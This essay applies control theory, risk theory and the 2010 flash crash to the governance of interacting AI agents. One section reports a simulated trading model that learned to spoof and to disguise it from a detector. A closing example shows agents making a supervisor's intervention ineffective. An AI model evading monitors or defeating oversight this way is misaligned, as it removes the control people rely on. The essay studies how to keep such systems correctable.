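# Governing interacting automated systems that cannot be predicted in advance

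## What it means to govern a system without predicting it

Regulators usually control a dangerous technology by working out beforehand what it will do, and then approving, restricting or forbidding it. This is not possible for some systems made up of many programs that react to one another, because nobody can forecast their joint behaviour well enough to judge it in advance. Stock exchanges and payment networks have long dealt with this problem through automatic halts, deliberate delays, limits on single actions, the reversal of transactions, trials, provisional rules and liability for harm. AI agents raise the same problem. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that plans and acts through tools or accounts with little human direction. Agents that work for different people and organisations can react to one another much as trading programs do.

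In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in one afternoon. It is a well-documented case of such a system failing, and of an automatic response to the failure.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain quantity, either at a stated price or at whatever price the market offers. A trading venue, meaning an exchange or similar system that matches buy and sell orders under one set of rules, keeps unmatched orders in an order book. Traders call a market deep or liquid when the book holds enough buy orders close to the current price for a large seller to sell without moving that price much. Market makers are firms that keep both buy and sell orders in the book and earn the small difference between their prices. An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index. The relevant one here is the E-mini, which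 tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Arbitrageurs keep the price of the future in line with the prices of the shares by buying whichever becomes cheaper relative to the other and selling the more expensive one.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reconstructs the afternoon. Staff of two American regulators wrote this report together: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. News of the European debt crisis had unsettled prices all day, and by 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-mini book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held.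 The report does not name the company, but officials identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to a *New York Times* summary reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in twenty minutes, whereas on an earlier occasion the company had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, using a mix of manual trading and programs that did consider price and time.

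High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell at very high speed, probably bought the first contracts, and they built up a net holding of about 3,300. They seldom hold more than three or four thousand, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, which raised the quota of the fund's selling program. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, and the program then aims to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders also trade another 10,000 among themselves in that first minute, the program aims to sell 1,800, even though no new buyer has arrived. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the fast traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, buy orders in the book fell to less than 1% of their morning level, and the price dropped another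 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 an exchange safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price began to climb shortly after trading resumed. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, even as the price rose. Because the program followed the same instructions during both the collapse and the recovery, it is hard to attribute the collapse to the program alone.

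Many individual shares had their worst minutes after the price of E-mini futures had started to recover. Arbitrageurs had spread the selling to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis and selling shares against them. Many market makers' automated systems paused when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that staff could check their data and risks. Some firms then returned with smaller offers, and a significant number left the market altogether. Several told investigators they had feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Orders to sell at any price now met only stub quotes, which are token bids far below the market price that market makers leave in place to meet a duty to quote at all times. Some shares sold for a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later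 cancelled these trades. By about 3:00, most securities were trading at ordinary prices again.

Bart Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner on the findings, concluded that there was "no one culprit". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which treats the crash as a case study for AI agents, reports that more recent studies ruled out the high-frequency programs as the cause of the crash, but did not rule out that they contributed to it by exploiting brief imbalances. It is harder to determine what caused the recovery. CME Group, the owner of the exchange, told regulators that the E-mini stopped falling at the moment of the pause, while the stock market, which had no such function, fell further. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but CME was defending its own safeguard, and a single afternoon is not enough to separate the effect of the pause from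 that of buyers who might have come anyway.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

The word "unpredictable" covers three conditions that are easy to confuse. First, a system's exact course may be impossible to compute even though its rules and odds are known, as with a roulette wheel. Second, its probabilities may be unknown. The economist Frank Knight distinguished these two conditions in 1921, as the sociologist James Short (1990) recalls in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*. Knight used "risk" for contingencies that a person can calculate and therefore insure, and "uncertainty" for those that cannot be calculated. Third, the kinds of failure may be impossible to list, which leaves nothing to assign a probability to. A firm that listed its possible losses on the morning of 6 May could easily have included a sharp fall in prices but left out the sale of a sound company's shares for a penny.

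Interaction prevents an observer from computing what a system will do because each program's output is an input to others. In the E-mini, the trading volume in one minute determined how much the fund sold in the next. That selling changed what the fast traders held, and their efforts to reduce those holdings made up much of the following minute's volume. To compute the path, an observer would need every participant's instructions and holdings and the exact sequence in which orders reached the exchange, since a tiny difference in timing can change which sell order meets the last buyer offering a good price. The slides of *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of E-mini trading data, report 15,422 traders in the contract that day, only 16 of them in the high-frequency group. No regulator had all their instructions, and a regulator that did would still have lacked the news from Europe and the decisions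 of frightened people.

Interaction also undermines the other two kinds of knowledge, the probabilities of failure and the list of possible failures. Probabilities come from past frequencies, which become unreliable when the mixture of programs changes. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) describes a simulation in which automated strategies trade assets that several investment funds hold in common. Collapse of the whole simulated system was unlikely but extensive when it happened, so a long calm record would be little evidence of safety. Extrapolation would also be unsafe, because where many funds held similar assets, more borrowing or more capital did not always change the speed of contagion in the same direction. These results come from a model and do not show how often real markets would collapse. The list of possible failures is hard to complete because 15,422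 traders form about 119 million pairs, in addition to larger groups, and testing each program alone examines none of these combinations. Programs can also fail together when none of them is faulty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that agents with similar strategies and a common signal may all try to sell at once, each behaving exactly as its owner intended.

### Acting without a forecast, and what it still requires

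Governing such a system without predicting it means relying on measures that work whatever the disturbance. These measures respond to something the system has visibly done, or limit what any participant can do, so the causes can be investigated later. Stop Logic is a simple example because it paused trading without any information about the mutual fund, Greek debt or the habits of fast traders. The pause came within seconds of the steepest fall, almost five months before the CFTC and SEC staffs published their explanation of the crash.

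Governing a system without predicting its failures still requires some prediction. Whoever sets the threshold for a halt needs some statistical knowledge of how the system behaves on ordinary days. The main share indices had already fallen by more than 4% on 6 May before the sudden plunge, which took off another 5–6%. A halt at 4% below the previous day's close would have stopped people from trading on genuine bad news, while one at 15% would never have taken effect. A regulator must also choose the right quantity to watch. Trading volume would have been a poor choice in the crash, because it soared while the number of willing buyers collapsed. Setting the length of a pause also requires a forecast of how soon buyers will return. These measures remove the need to forecast a particular failure and its cause, but they still depend on a rougher estimate of normal variation, which becomes less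 accurate as participants and their programs change.

### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the general argument for this approach in *Searching for Safety* (1988). In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he described anticipation as control "by a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. His example is a ban on the sale of certain drugs. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear, and to learn from them. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only for someone who knows what harm to expect, how probable it is and which remedy will prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it needs a large stock of general resources, such as knowledge, wealth, communication and organisational capacity, that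 people can use on problems they did not foresee.

Wildavsky supported prevention in some cases, though his liking for provocation made it easy to read him as opposing it altogether. According to Short, he preferred anticipation where change is predictable and people know what to do about it, and resilience where either condition fails. Acting on a good forecast with poor knowledge of remedies may itself do harm. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) had already conceded that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond. He argued that society should guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the others as they came.

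Short raised two objections to Wildavsky's argument that apply to automated systems. Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms and paid little attention to who suffers the harms, but the people injured by an error may have had no part in the trial and no share in its gains. Wildavsky also held that a system can stay stable only if its parts are free to fail, and that backups and competition make these failures tolerable. This is true only if a part can fail without bringing down the parts meant to replace it. On 6 May the market makers were one another's backups, and many withdrew at the same time.

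### Complexity, coupling and the cost of added safeguards

Resilience depends on having time to respond, which some systems do not allow. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), classified technologies by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In the definition quoted in the essay *When Accidents Are Normal*, a system has interactive complexity if its components can interact "outside the normal production sequence", whether or not anyone designed them to. Tight coupling means that there is no slack, so a change in one part affects the next before anybody can intervene. A system with both properties is prone to what Perrow called system accidents, in which failures that are trivial alone, and that each have a backup, combine in a way the designers did not anticipate. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, stresses that "normal" means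 that such accidents follow from the structure of the system, not that they are frequent.

Engineers usually add another alarm or safeguard, but Perrow warned that each addition makes the system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The flash crash fits this warning fairly well. Each market maker's automatic pause protected its own firm, but together the pauses removed buyers from the stock market just when sellers most needed them. The stub quotes, which existed because a rule required that there always be a price, produced prices of a penny. CME's pause was also an added safeguard, but it put a little slack into the E-mini market because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment, whereas the firms' private pauses stopped only one side of the trade.

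Perrow's theory is better at explaining accidents than at forecasting them. It gives no figure for how much complexity is too much, and a system that has never failed does not refute it. A system's complexity and coupling can also change. Air traffic control became less complex and less tightly coupled as its organisation and equipment improved. Change in the other direction can go unnoticed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes this point in treating the crash as a precedent for the gradual loss of control over AI, observing that the market fell within minutes but the shift to automated trading had taken years. The crash involved no AI agents and no loss of life, so it is a precedent for how automated systems come to depend on one another, not for the scale of harm.

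Together, the two theories imply that resilience in a fast system requires preparation. People can study a crash afterwards, but only a device already in place can act in its first seconds. The device's designers have to decide beforehand what it will stop and for whom, but they don't need to know what will set it off.

### Sorting the responses by when they act

The available responses differ most usefully in their timing, because timing determines what a regulator has to know in advance.

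| When the response acts | Forms it takes | What it requires in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Checks that reject an oversized order or payment; deliberate delays; trials in a bounded setting; release to growing shares of users | An estimate of how large, fast or widespread an action may safely be |
| During a disturbance | A halt of the whole market; a moving range of permitted prices; a kill switch that stops one participant | A measure of normal variation, and someone with the power to stop the activity |
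| After harm | Restoring an earlier recorded state; a new transaction that offsets the old one; payment of damages | Reliable records of who did what, and a loss that reversal or money can repair |
| On the rules themselves | Expiry dates; duties to review | A date or an event that forces the review |

Some measures belong in more than one row. Liability applies after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying may make a deployer (the person or organisation that puts an AI agent to work) more careful beforehand. A delay postpones every action, including those taken during a disturbance, when the extra time is most useful.

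Responding after harm requires the least foresight, but it fails when the loss cannot be repaired. Wildavsky himself allowed an exception for such harms, agreeing that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale damage. A limit on the size of an action can help prevent such damage without a forecast of the failure, provided somebody can say how much loss would be too much. Rule changes are far too slow to stop a crash in progress, but regulators can use them to correct a limit or threshold that has proved wrong, as the SEC did when it introduced trading halts for single stocks in response to the events of 6 May.

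## Correcting errors after they appear, and how varied a regulator's responses must be

Halting a market, cancelling a trade and revising a threshold are reactions to something that has already gone wrong. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby developed a general theory of such reactions as part of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His theory applies to thermostats, animals and stock exchanges, and it describes limits on what a regulator can achieve when it acts late and has few possible responses.

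### Regulation by cause and regulation by error

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes regulation as keeping certain essential variables within acceptable limits despite disturbances. Sometimes a regulator can act on the disturbance itself. For example, a mouse that reaches its hole before the cat's claws strike avoids injury by reacting to the threat. A thermostat in a water bath cannot do this. If somebody is about to lower a cold flask into the water, the thermostat receives no information about the flask until the temperature starts to drop. Its regulation is error-controlled, meaning it acts on an observed deviation instead of the cause.

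Error-controlled regulation can never be perfect, because the regulator's only source of information is the error it is supposed to remove. If a thermostat held the water at exactly the same temperature, it would have no sign of a disturbance to act on. Ashby considered some error tolerable where harm comes in degrees. An animal can become quite dehydrated and still recover by drinking, so a small error can supply the information that prevents a large one. This reasoning does not apply where even the smallest error is fatal.

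Ashby later took a harsher view of error control. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), he and the engineer Roger Conant called it "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". They gave the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Nerves in the skin detect the cold, and the body generates heat before the blood has cooled at all. A centre in the brain also responds to cooled blood, but only as a reserve.

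This ranking holds only where the regulator can sense the cause. To regulate by cause, the water bath would need one detector for cold flasks, another for open doors and another for patches of sunlight, and it would still fail when something else changed the temperature. A single thermometer registers the change whatever the cause. Nobody can list all the ways a market or a large group of AI agents might fail, so covering every cause matters more there than regulating perfectly. Ashby also described passive blocks, such as a tortoise's shell, which weaken blows and bites without any information about them. A cap on the size of a single order works much the same way.

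### The law of requisite variety

Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinct states that a system, a disturbance or a regulator's set of responses can take. He explained why variety matters with a game. A disturbance selects a row of a table, the regulator sees the row and selects a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. In the table below, columns α, β and γ come from one of Ashby's tables, and the last column adds a halt.

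| Disturbance | α | β | γ | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c | stopped |
| 2 | a | c | b | stopped |
| 3 | c | b | a | stopped |

Leaving the halt aside, a regulator can always produce outcome *a* by responding to the three disturbances with β, α and γ respectively. If α is its only response, the outcome is *b*, *a* or *c* depending on the disturbance, and the regulator has no control over which.

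To generalise this, Ashby assumed that the regulator knows which disturbance it faces and gives one definite response to each, and that under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so *c* responses can produce it for at most *c* disturbances. Therefore, *r* disturbances leave at least *r/c* distinct outcomes. With 64 disturbances and 4 responses, at least 16 outcomes remain, however well the regulator chooses.

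This is the law of requisite variety. It is usually written with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

O ≥ D − R

Here D, R and O are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes. In base 2, the example becomes 6 − 2 = 4 bits, or 16 outcomes. When the number of disturbances is fixed, only more responses can lower the minimum number of outcomes.

Ashby's law gives the minimum number of different outcomes a regulator can achieve, and badly chosen responses will leave more. The law doesn't take into account how good or bad those outcomes are. Sixteen outcomes might be harmless variations in price, while a single constant outcome might be bankruptcy. Ashby pointed out that no experiment could overturn the law, since it concerns the possible arrangements of a table of disturbances and responses, but a real system may not fit the table. Nobody can count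 the disturbances that might strike a stock exchange, so its operators cannot use the law to calculate how many responses they need. The law does imply that a few responses cannot hold outcomes constant unless many disturbances can be made to end in the same way.

A halt makes them end in nearly the same way. Its column in the table contains one outcome repeated in every row, which breaks Ashby's assumption that no column repeats an outcome. He covered such cases with an extension of the law. If each outcome can occur up to *k* times in a column, the minimum becomes:

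O ≥ D − log k − R

Suppose all 64 disturbances end with trading stopped. Then *k* is 64 and its logarithm is 6. With only one response, the last term is the logarithm of 1, which is 0, so the minimum is 6 − 6 − 0 = 0 bits, or one outcome. A crude response can therefore handle many different disturbances if it stops the result from depending on the disturbance.

Real halts do not completely cut the connection between disturbances and outcomes. Markets that have all stopped may still differ in their last prices and in who bears the losses. If a halt left four distinguishable conditions, each following 16 of the 64 disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes would be four. A halt also stops useful activity, so the regulator needs at least enough information to tell whether anything is wrong. Where the stoppage is itself the harm, as when a payment network fails to deliver wages on time, a halt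 produces the same unacceptable outcome whatever the disturbance.

### Delay and the four requirements

In Ashby's game the regulator chooses before the outcome is settled. An error-controlled regulator has already lost some of that time, and the cost depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose that a loss stands at L₀ when the regulator could first detect it, that it doubles every T seconds, and that the response takes τ seconds to have its effect. The loss is then:

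L = L₀ × 2^(τ/T)

With a doubling time of 10 seconds and a response time of one minute, a loss of $10,000 doubles six times, to $640,000. If the response takes 30 seconds, the loss doubles only three times, to $80,000. The response time τ includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do, sending the instruction and waiting for it to work, so a fast switch is of little use if its operator is slow to decide.

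In the formula, doubling T, the time losses take to double, helps exactly as much as halving the response time τ. This is one reason to slow a system down even when nobody knows what might go wrong in it. Halving the loss at which an alarm goes off saves as much as responding one doubling time sooner, but causes more false alarms. A regulator that can tolerate a 100-fold increase in losses must respond within about 6.6 doublings. That is 66 seconds if losses double every 10 seconds, but less than 7 seconds if they double every second, which leaves little time for a human to decide. Losses eventually stop doubling because the money or the connected systems run out, and nobody knows T in advance for a new kind of failure, so the formula is best used to compare designs under several assumed doubling times.

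An error-controlled regulator has to detect the error, because it receives no other information. The quantity it watches must change soon after harm begins, but many harms leave prices or account balances looking normal for some time. The regulator also has to act before the loss has multiplied beyond what people can bear.

The regulator must then act strongly enough to stop the growth. A loss that doubles every 10 seconds grows by about 7% a second, so a measure that recovers 5% of the loss each second slows the growth without stopping it. The regulator also needs varied responses, so that at least one works against the disturbance it faces.

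Finally, the response must leave a state from which the system can recover. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise by defining a regulating set as a set of acceptable states, covering both the regulator and its environment, that the system never leaves once inside. A system can be in an acceptable state but outside any regulating set if its next steps lead to harm. For example, a halt might stop an AI agent after it has sold a company's old insurance policy but before it has bought the new one. No loss has occurred yet, but the company is uninsured while the halt lasts.

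The market makers' private pauses on 6 May 2010 met the first two requirements but not the last, because they left the stock market with hardly any buyers.

### Whether a good regulator must be a model

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper implies an objection to this whole approach. If every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates, people cannot govern a system they cannot model. Conant and Ashby concluded that making a model was now "compulsory". Their result has since appeared in arguments about AI, including *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which cites it together with the law of requisite variety and the imperfection of error control.

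What the two men proved is much narrower. They measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it rises as outcomes become more numerous and more evenly spread. Suppose that in one state of the system, a regulator sometimes chooses a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. The best regulator therefore allows only one outcome for each state. Several responses may produce that outcome, but choosing among them at random adds complexity without benefit, so the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. Its response is a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby called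 this function a model.

Few people would use the word "model" that way. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought the paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had seen on a piece of mathematics. A regulator that only copied the system's state would count as a model of it, and the proof implicitly assumes that the regulator sees this state perfectly. Alfred Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that a "good" regulator may even give the same response in every state, which nobody would sensibly call modelling. A halt that produces the same outcome whatever the disturbance is one such regulator. He also repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350°F, which is useless but counts as good because the temperature has very low entropy. An exchange that never opened would also count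 as good, because its prices would never change.

The theorem's premises also exclude the systems discussed here. Conant and Ashby assumed that each state of the system had a probability that stayed constant or changed slowly. A regulator does not have such probabilities when the mixture of programs keeps changing. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls the premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) removes one premise by allowing chance to affect the outcome even when the state and the response are fixed, but this does not make a function into a model in the ordinary sense.

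Other results come closer to the claim in the paper's title. Wentworth found that a regulator must contain a model if it makes the best possible decisions, receives its information in stages, is penalized for storing information, and can face many different problems depending on what it learns later. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model, but they explicitly decline to conclude that designers must start by building one. The model they allow can be trivial. A doorstop, for example, keeps a door open without any changing internal state. An observer can attribute to it a fixed belief that the door is somewhere the doorstop works, though there is little reason to take that belief seriously.

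Control theory has a stronger result, the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller can regulate perfectly against a whole class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. Error control is not meant to be perfect, so this requirement is not a serious obstacle to it.

Governing without prediction is therefore compatible with Conant and Ashby's theorem. The theorem describes the most constant outcome that a regulator could achieve, whereas meeting the four requirements only means keeping losses to what people can bear and repair. The objection still applies in part to more refined responses. To stop one faulty agent and leave the rest running, a regulator needs to know which agent is at fault, whereas to stop everything it needs to know only that something is wrong.

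### Adding variety with automated supervisors

Some researchers propose using additional programs to supply this knowledge and many more responses. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) designed such a scheme for AI in finance. Software modules beside each AI model would watch its behaviour and could slow or isolate it within milliseconds. Each firm would combine the reports from its own models and could restrict those models or trigger a circuit breaker, an automatic halt. Regulators would run programs to look for dangerous patterns across firms, and independent auditors would run their own checks.

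Such a scheme could add much variety. A regulator that can only halt ten agents together has two responses: halt them all or leave them all running. With a separate kill switch for each agent, it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. But Ashby also showed that a regulator can achieve no more than the information passing through it allows. If the supervisors can see only that total losses are rising, they have no basis for choosing among the combinations, and the extra switches help very little. Extra copies of one supervisor add no variety, although they help if one copy breaks down. Kurshan and colleagues recommend both spare modules and modules of different designs, but in Ashby's terms only the different designs can add responses.

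Their test case is spoofing, in which a trader places orders it does not intend to fill in order to mislead others about demand. Spoofing is a useful test because a halt triggered by falling prices could easily miss it. In one simulation they describe, a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise this as ordinary market making. The researchers then set a second model to detect spoofing, and the first could eventually escape detection only by becoming an honest market maker. In another simulation, a program rewarded only for profit discovered spoofing by itself. Changing its training to penalise behaviour resembling known spoofing strategies made spoofing significantly rarer.

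The experiments in Kurshan and colleagues' case came from earlier studies of individual remedies. The paper proposes where each remedy might fit into its scheme but does not run the layers together, so the case does not support their claim that the layers isolate harmful behaviour in real time. The experiments do support the more modest claim that an automated supervisor can discourage a kind of misconduct its designers already know. A supervisor trained on known spoofing strategies still depends on somebody having foreseen spoofing, and traders may also learn to evade it.

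The proposed firm-level modules might catch spoofing that several agents split between them, which a monitor of a single agent could not detect. In the spoofing example, however, the regulators' modules would record a suspicious pattern across firms and refer it to human investigators, which is too slow when a loss doubles every few seconds. The fastest modules would isolate a model when its behaviour passed preset limits, much as market makers' systems paused themselves on 6 May. If many of them acted at once, they could again remove the participants on whom everyone else relied. The modules are also programs that react to other programs, so they add to the interactions that made the system hard to predict.

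Automated supervisors are therefore more promising for familiar kinds of misconduct than for failures nobody has imagined. A designer would still want a simple way to halt the systems when an unforeseen failure occurs, just as a cow has a reflex that responds after its blood has cooled.

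## Why control is easiest before harms are known, and the value of staying able to reverse

Correcting errors after they appear works only if somebody can still change the system. In a market crash, a response can come a minute too late. The chance to correct errors can also shrink over years, as people and other machines come to rely on a technology before its harms are clear, which makes it slow and expensive to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this slower problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and later writers call it the Collingridge dilemma.

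### The dilemma and its premises

Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. People must know that it causes them, or will cause them, and they must be able to change it. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates the argument as a formal dilemma, roughly as follows:

1. A technology is at either an early or a late stage of development.
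2. At an early stage, nobody knows which changes to make, so control is impossible.
3. At a late stage, change is expensive, difficult and slow, so control is impractical.
4. Control is therefore either impossible or impractical.

Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. By the time these harms were obvious, cars were hard to change.

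The third premise depends on entrenchment, in which technologies come to rely on one another until changing one means changing many. Forecasts can add to entrenchment. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes what Collingridge called the hedging circle in energy planning. Planners expected demand to grow and built generous supply just in case. Consumers responded by using more, which seemed to confirm the forecast. Because planners thought of error mainly as a failure to meet demand, expanding the existing system looked safer than improving efficiency or building smaller, decentralised plants.

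In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) question three assumptions behind the dilemma. The first is that development runs from early to late, though Collingridge was vague about where one ends and the other begins. The second is that knowledge means predicting consequences, and the third is that the power to control a technology lies with outsiders such as politicians. Liebert and Schmidt reply that researchers can shape a technology from within, and that people can debate its purposes before they know its effects. A company can ask what its purchasing agents are for before it builds them, but this helps less with interacting programs, which can cause harm together even when each has an acceptable purpose.

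History also weakens the second premise. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering about forty years of regulation, points out that new technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms. A new engine, for example, may still emit a pollutant that regulators know how to measure and limit. Civil aviation and nuclear power were harder to analyse, but fairly few organisations ran them, and those organisations were competent and used several layers of safeguards. The article finds regulation more difficult when the causes of harm are newly identified, the risk depends heavily on how people respond, or the technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. AI agents seem to have all of these features, but some of their harms would occur through payments and orders, which regulators already know how to count and cap.

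### Preferring decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge thought mistakes were unavoidable, but he did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised people to prefer corrigible decisions, meaning ones that are easy to correct. In the definition Croy quotes, a decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly and at little expense.

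According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge associated inflexibility with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. A system of many small units leaves more choices open, though it loses some economies of scale. But a thousand small AI agents that all depend on one model or one message format may be as hard to change as a single large machine.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew to expect it. Knowing that mistakes will happen doesn't settle the amount, since they may be trivial or rare. Croy argues that under complete ignorance there is no reason to prefer one path of development to another. He thinks most technologies fall between ignorance and knowledge, and he recommends developing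 some corrigible options rather than requiring every technology to be corrigible.

Liebert and Schmidt warn that people might stop developing new technologies if they took Collingridge's criteria seriously. Genus and Stirling see a tension between his preference for small steps and the rapid, large-scale transformation that problems such as climate change call for. They add that he never explained how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them real influence over decisions.

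### Putting a value on the ability to reverse

Economists can calculate the value of keeping a choice open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced quasi-option value, which is the value of the information a person gains by delaying an irreversible decision. Claude Henry published related work the same year. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, this value arises when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn by waiting.

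Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. Let B₁ be the later benefit of going ahead and B₀ the later benefit of holding back. Both are uncertain now but become known before the second period. The quasi-option value is then:

QOV = E[max(B₁, B₀)] − max(E[B₁], E[B₀])

E is the expected value, or probability-weighted average. The first term describes someone who learns the facts before choosing, and the second describes someone who chooses now using averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns first can always make the same choice as someone who does not.

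Suppose that deploying a group of AI agents yields 100 with probability 0.8 and causes an irreversible loss of 300 otherwise. The average is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so a deployer who looks only at averages would go ahead. A deployer who could first find out which case applied would go ahead only in the good one, and would expect 0.8 × 100 = 80. The difference, 60, is the quasi-option value. Waiting is worthwhile if the benefits lost by waiting are less than 60. If they are more, the deployer should act at once, even though the decision is irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible decisions should always be delayed.

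The result is less general when people can choose how much to invest, rather than only whether to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that uncertainty and irreversibility favour caution more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to shift benefits between periods. Measurements of the effect's size also vary. The OECD chapter reports that quasi-option value justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of the average amount they would pay.

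Waiting to deploy a system helps only if the information needed can be obtained without deploying it. Fisher and Hanemann use the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough to sell. When only deployment can provide the information, the case for *some* deployment is stronger. This is often true of AI agents, because some of their joint behaviour appears only when they interact.

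Suppose a deployer can pay 15 more to keep the deployment reversible, which cuts the loss in the bad case from 300 to 30. The average becomes 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 − 15 = 59, which is 39 better than full deployment. This assumes that the warning always comes in time. If it comes in time with probability *q*, the average is 5 + 54*q*, and reversibility is worth its cost when *q* exceeds 15/54, or about 0.28.

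More generally, let *p* be the probability of the bad case, S the loss that a timely reversal prevents and *c* the extra cost. Reversibility is worth paying for when:

p × q × S > c

This gives a partial answer to Croy. With S at 270 and *c* at 15, if a warning always comes in time, the cost is justified when the chance of harm is above about 5.6%. If only half of warnings come in time, the chance must be above about 11%. A deployer can judge this without knowing what form the harm will take. Croy's objection still applies to S, since somebody has to estimate the size of a loss that nobody has seen.

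The value of *q* also depends on whether people accept a warning. Genus and Stirling recall Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge used the case to show how a few experts can dominate a field and make errors harder to discover.

### How a restriction can stop working while it still operates

Even a timely warning is useless if the means of intervention no longer work. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, illustrate this with an imagined delivery network run by AI agents. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first every delivery needs a fresh route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Then the checkers begin saving verified routes for reuse, and the repair agents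 learn to restore failed relays. When the supervisor next tries to close a region, a checker passes an old route through a repaired relay, and vehicles continue to enter. Every agent has stayed within its role, and the supervisor can still withhold routes, but doing so no longer closes the region.

Han and Boyle define control by whether an intervention keeps the probability of a prohibited effect below a ceiling while keeping useful service above a floor. The table applies this test to their example, using invented figures with a ceiling of 1% and a floor of 80%.

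| Intervention | Risk of entry before the agents learn | Risk of entry afterwards | Other deliveries that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes | 0.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Require current authorisation at dispatch | 0.5% | 0.5% | 85% |
| Shut down the network | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Withholding routes passes the test only before the agents learn. Shutting down the network always prevents entry but never meets the minimum service level. Requiring authorisation at dispatch passes before and after the agents learn, because better planning does not give an agent permission to send a vehicle. It would also fail if dispatchers found a way to bypass the check.

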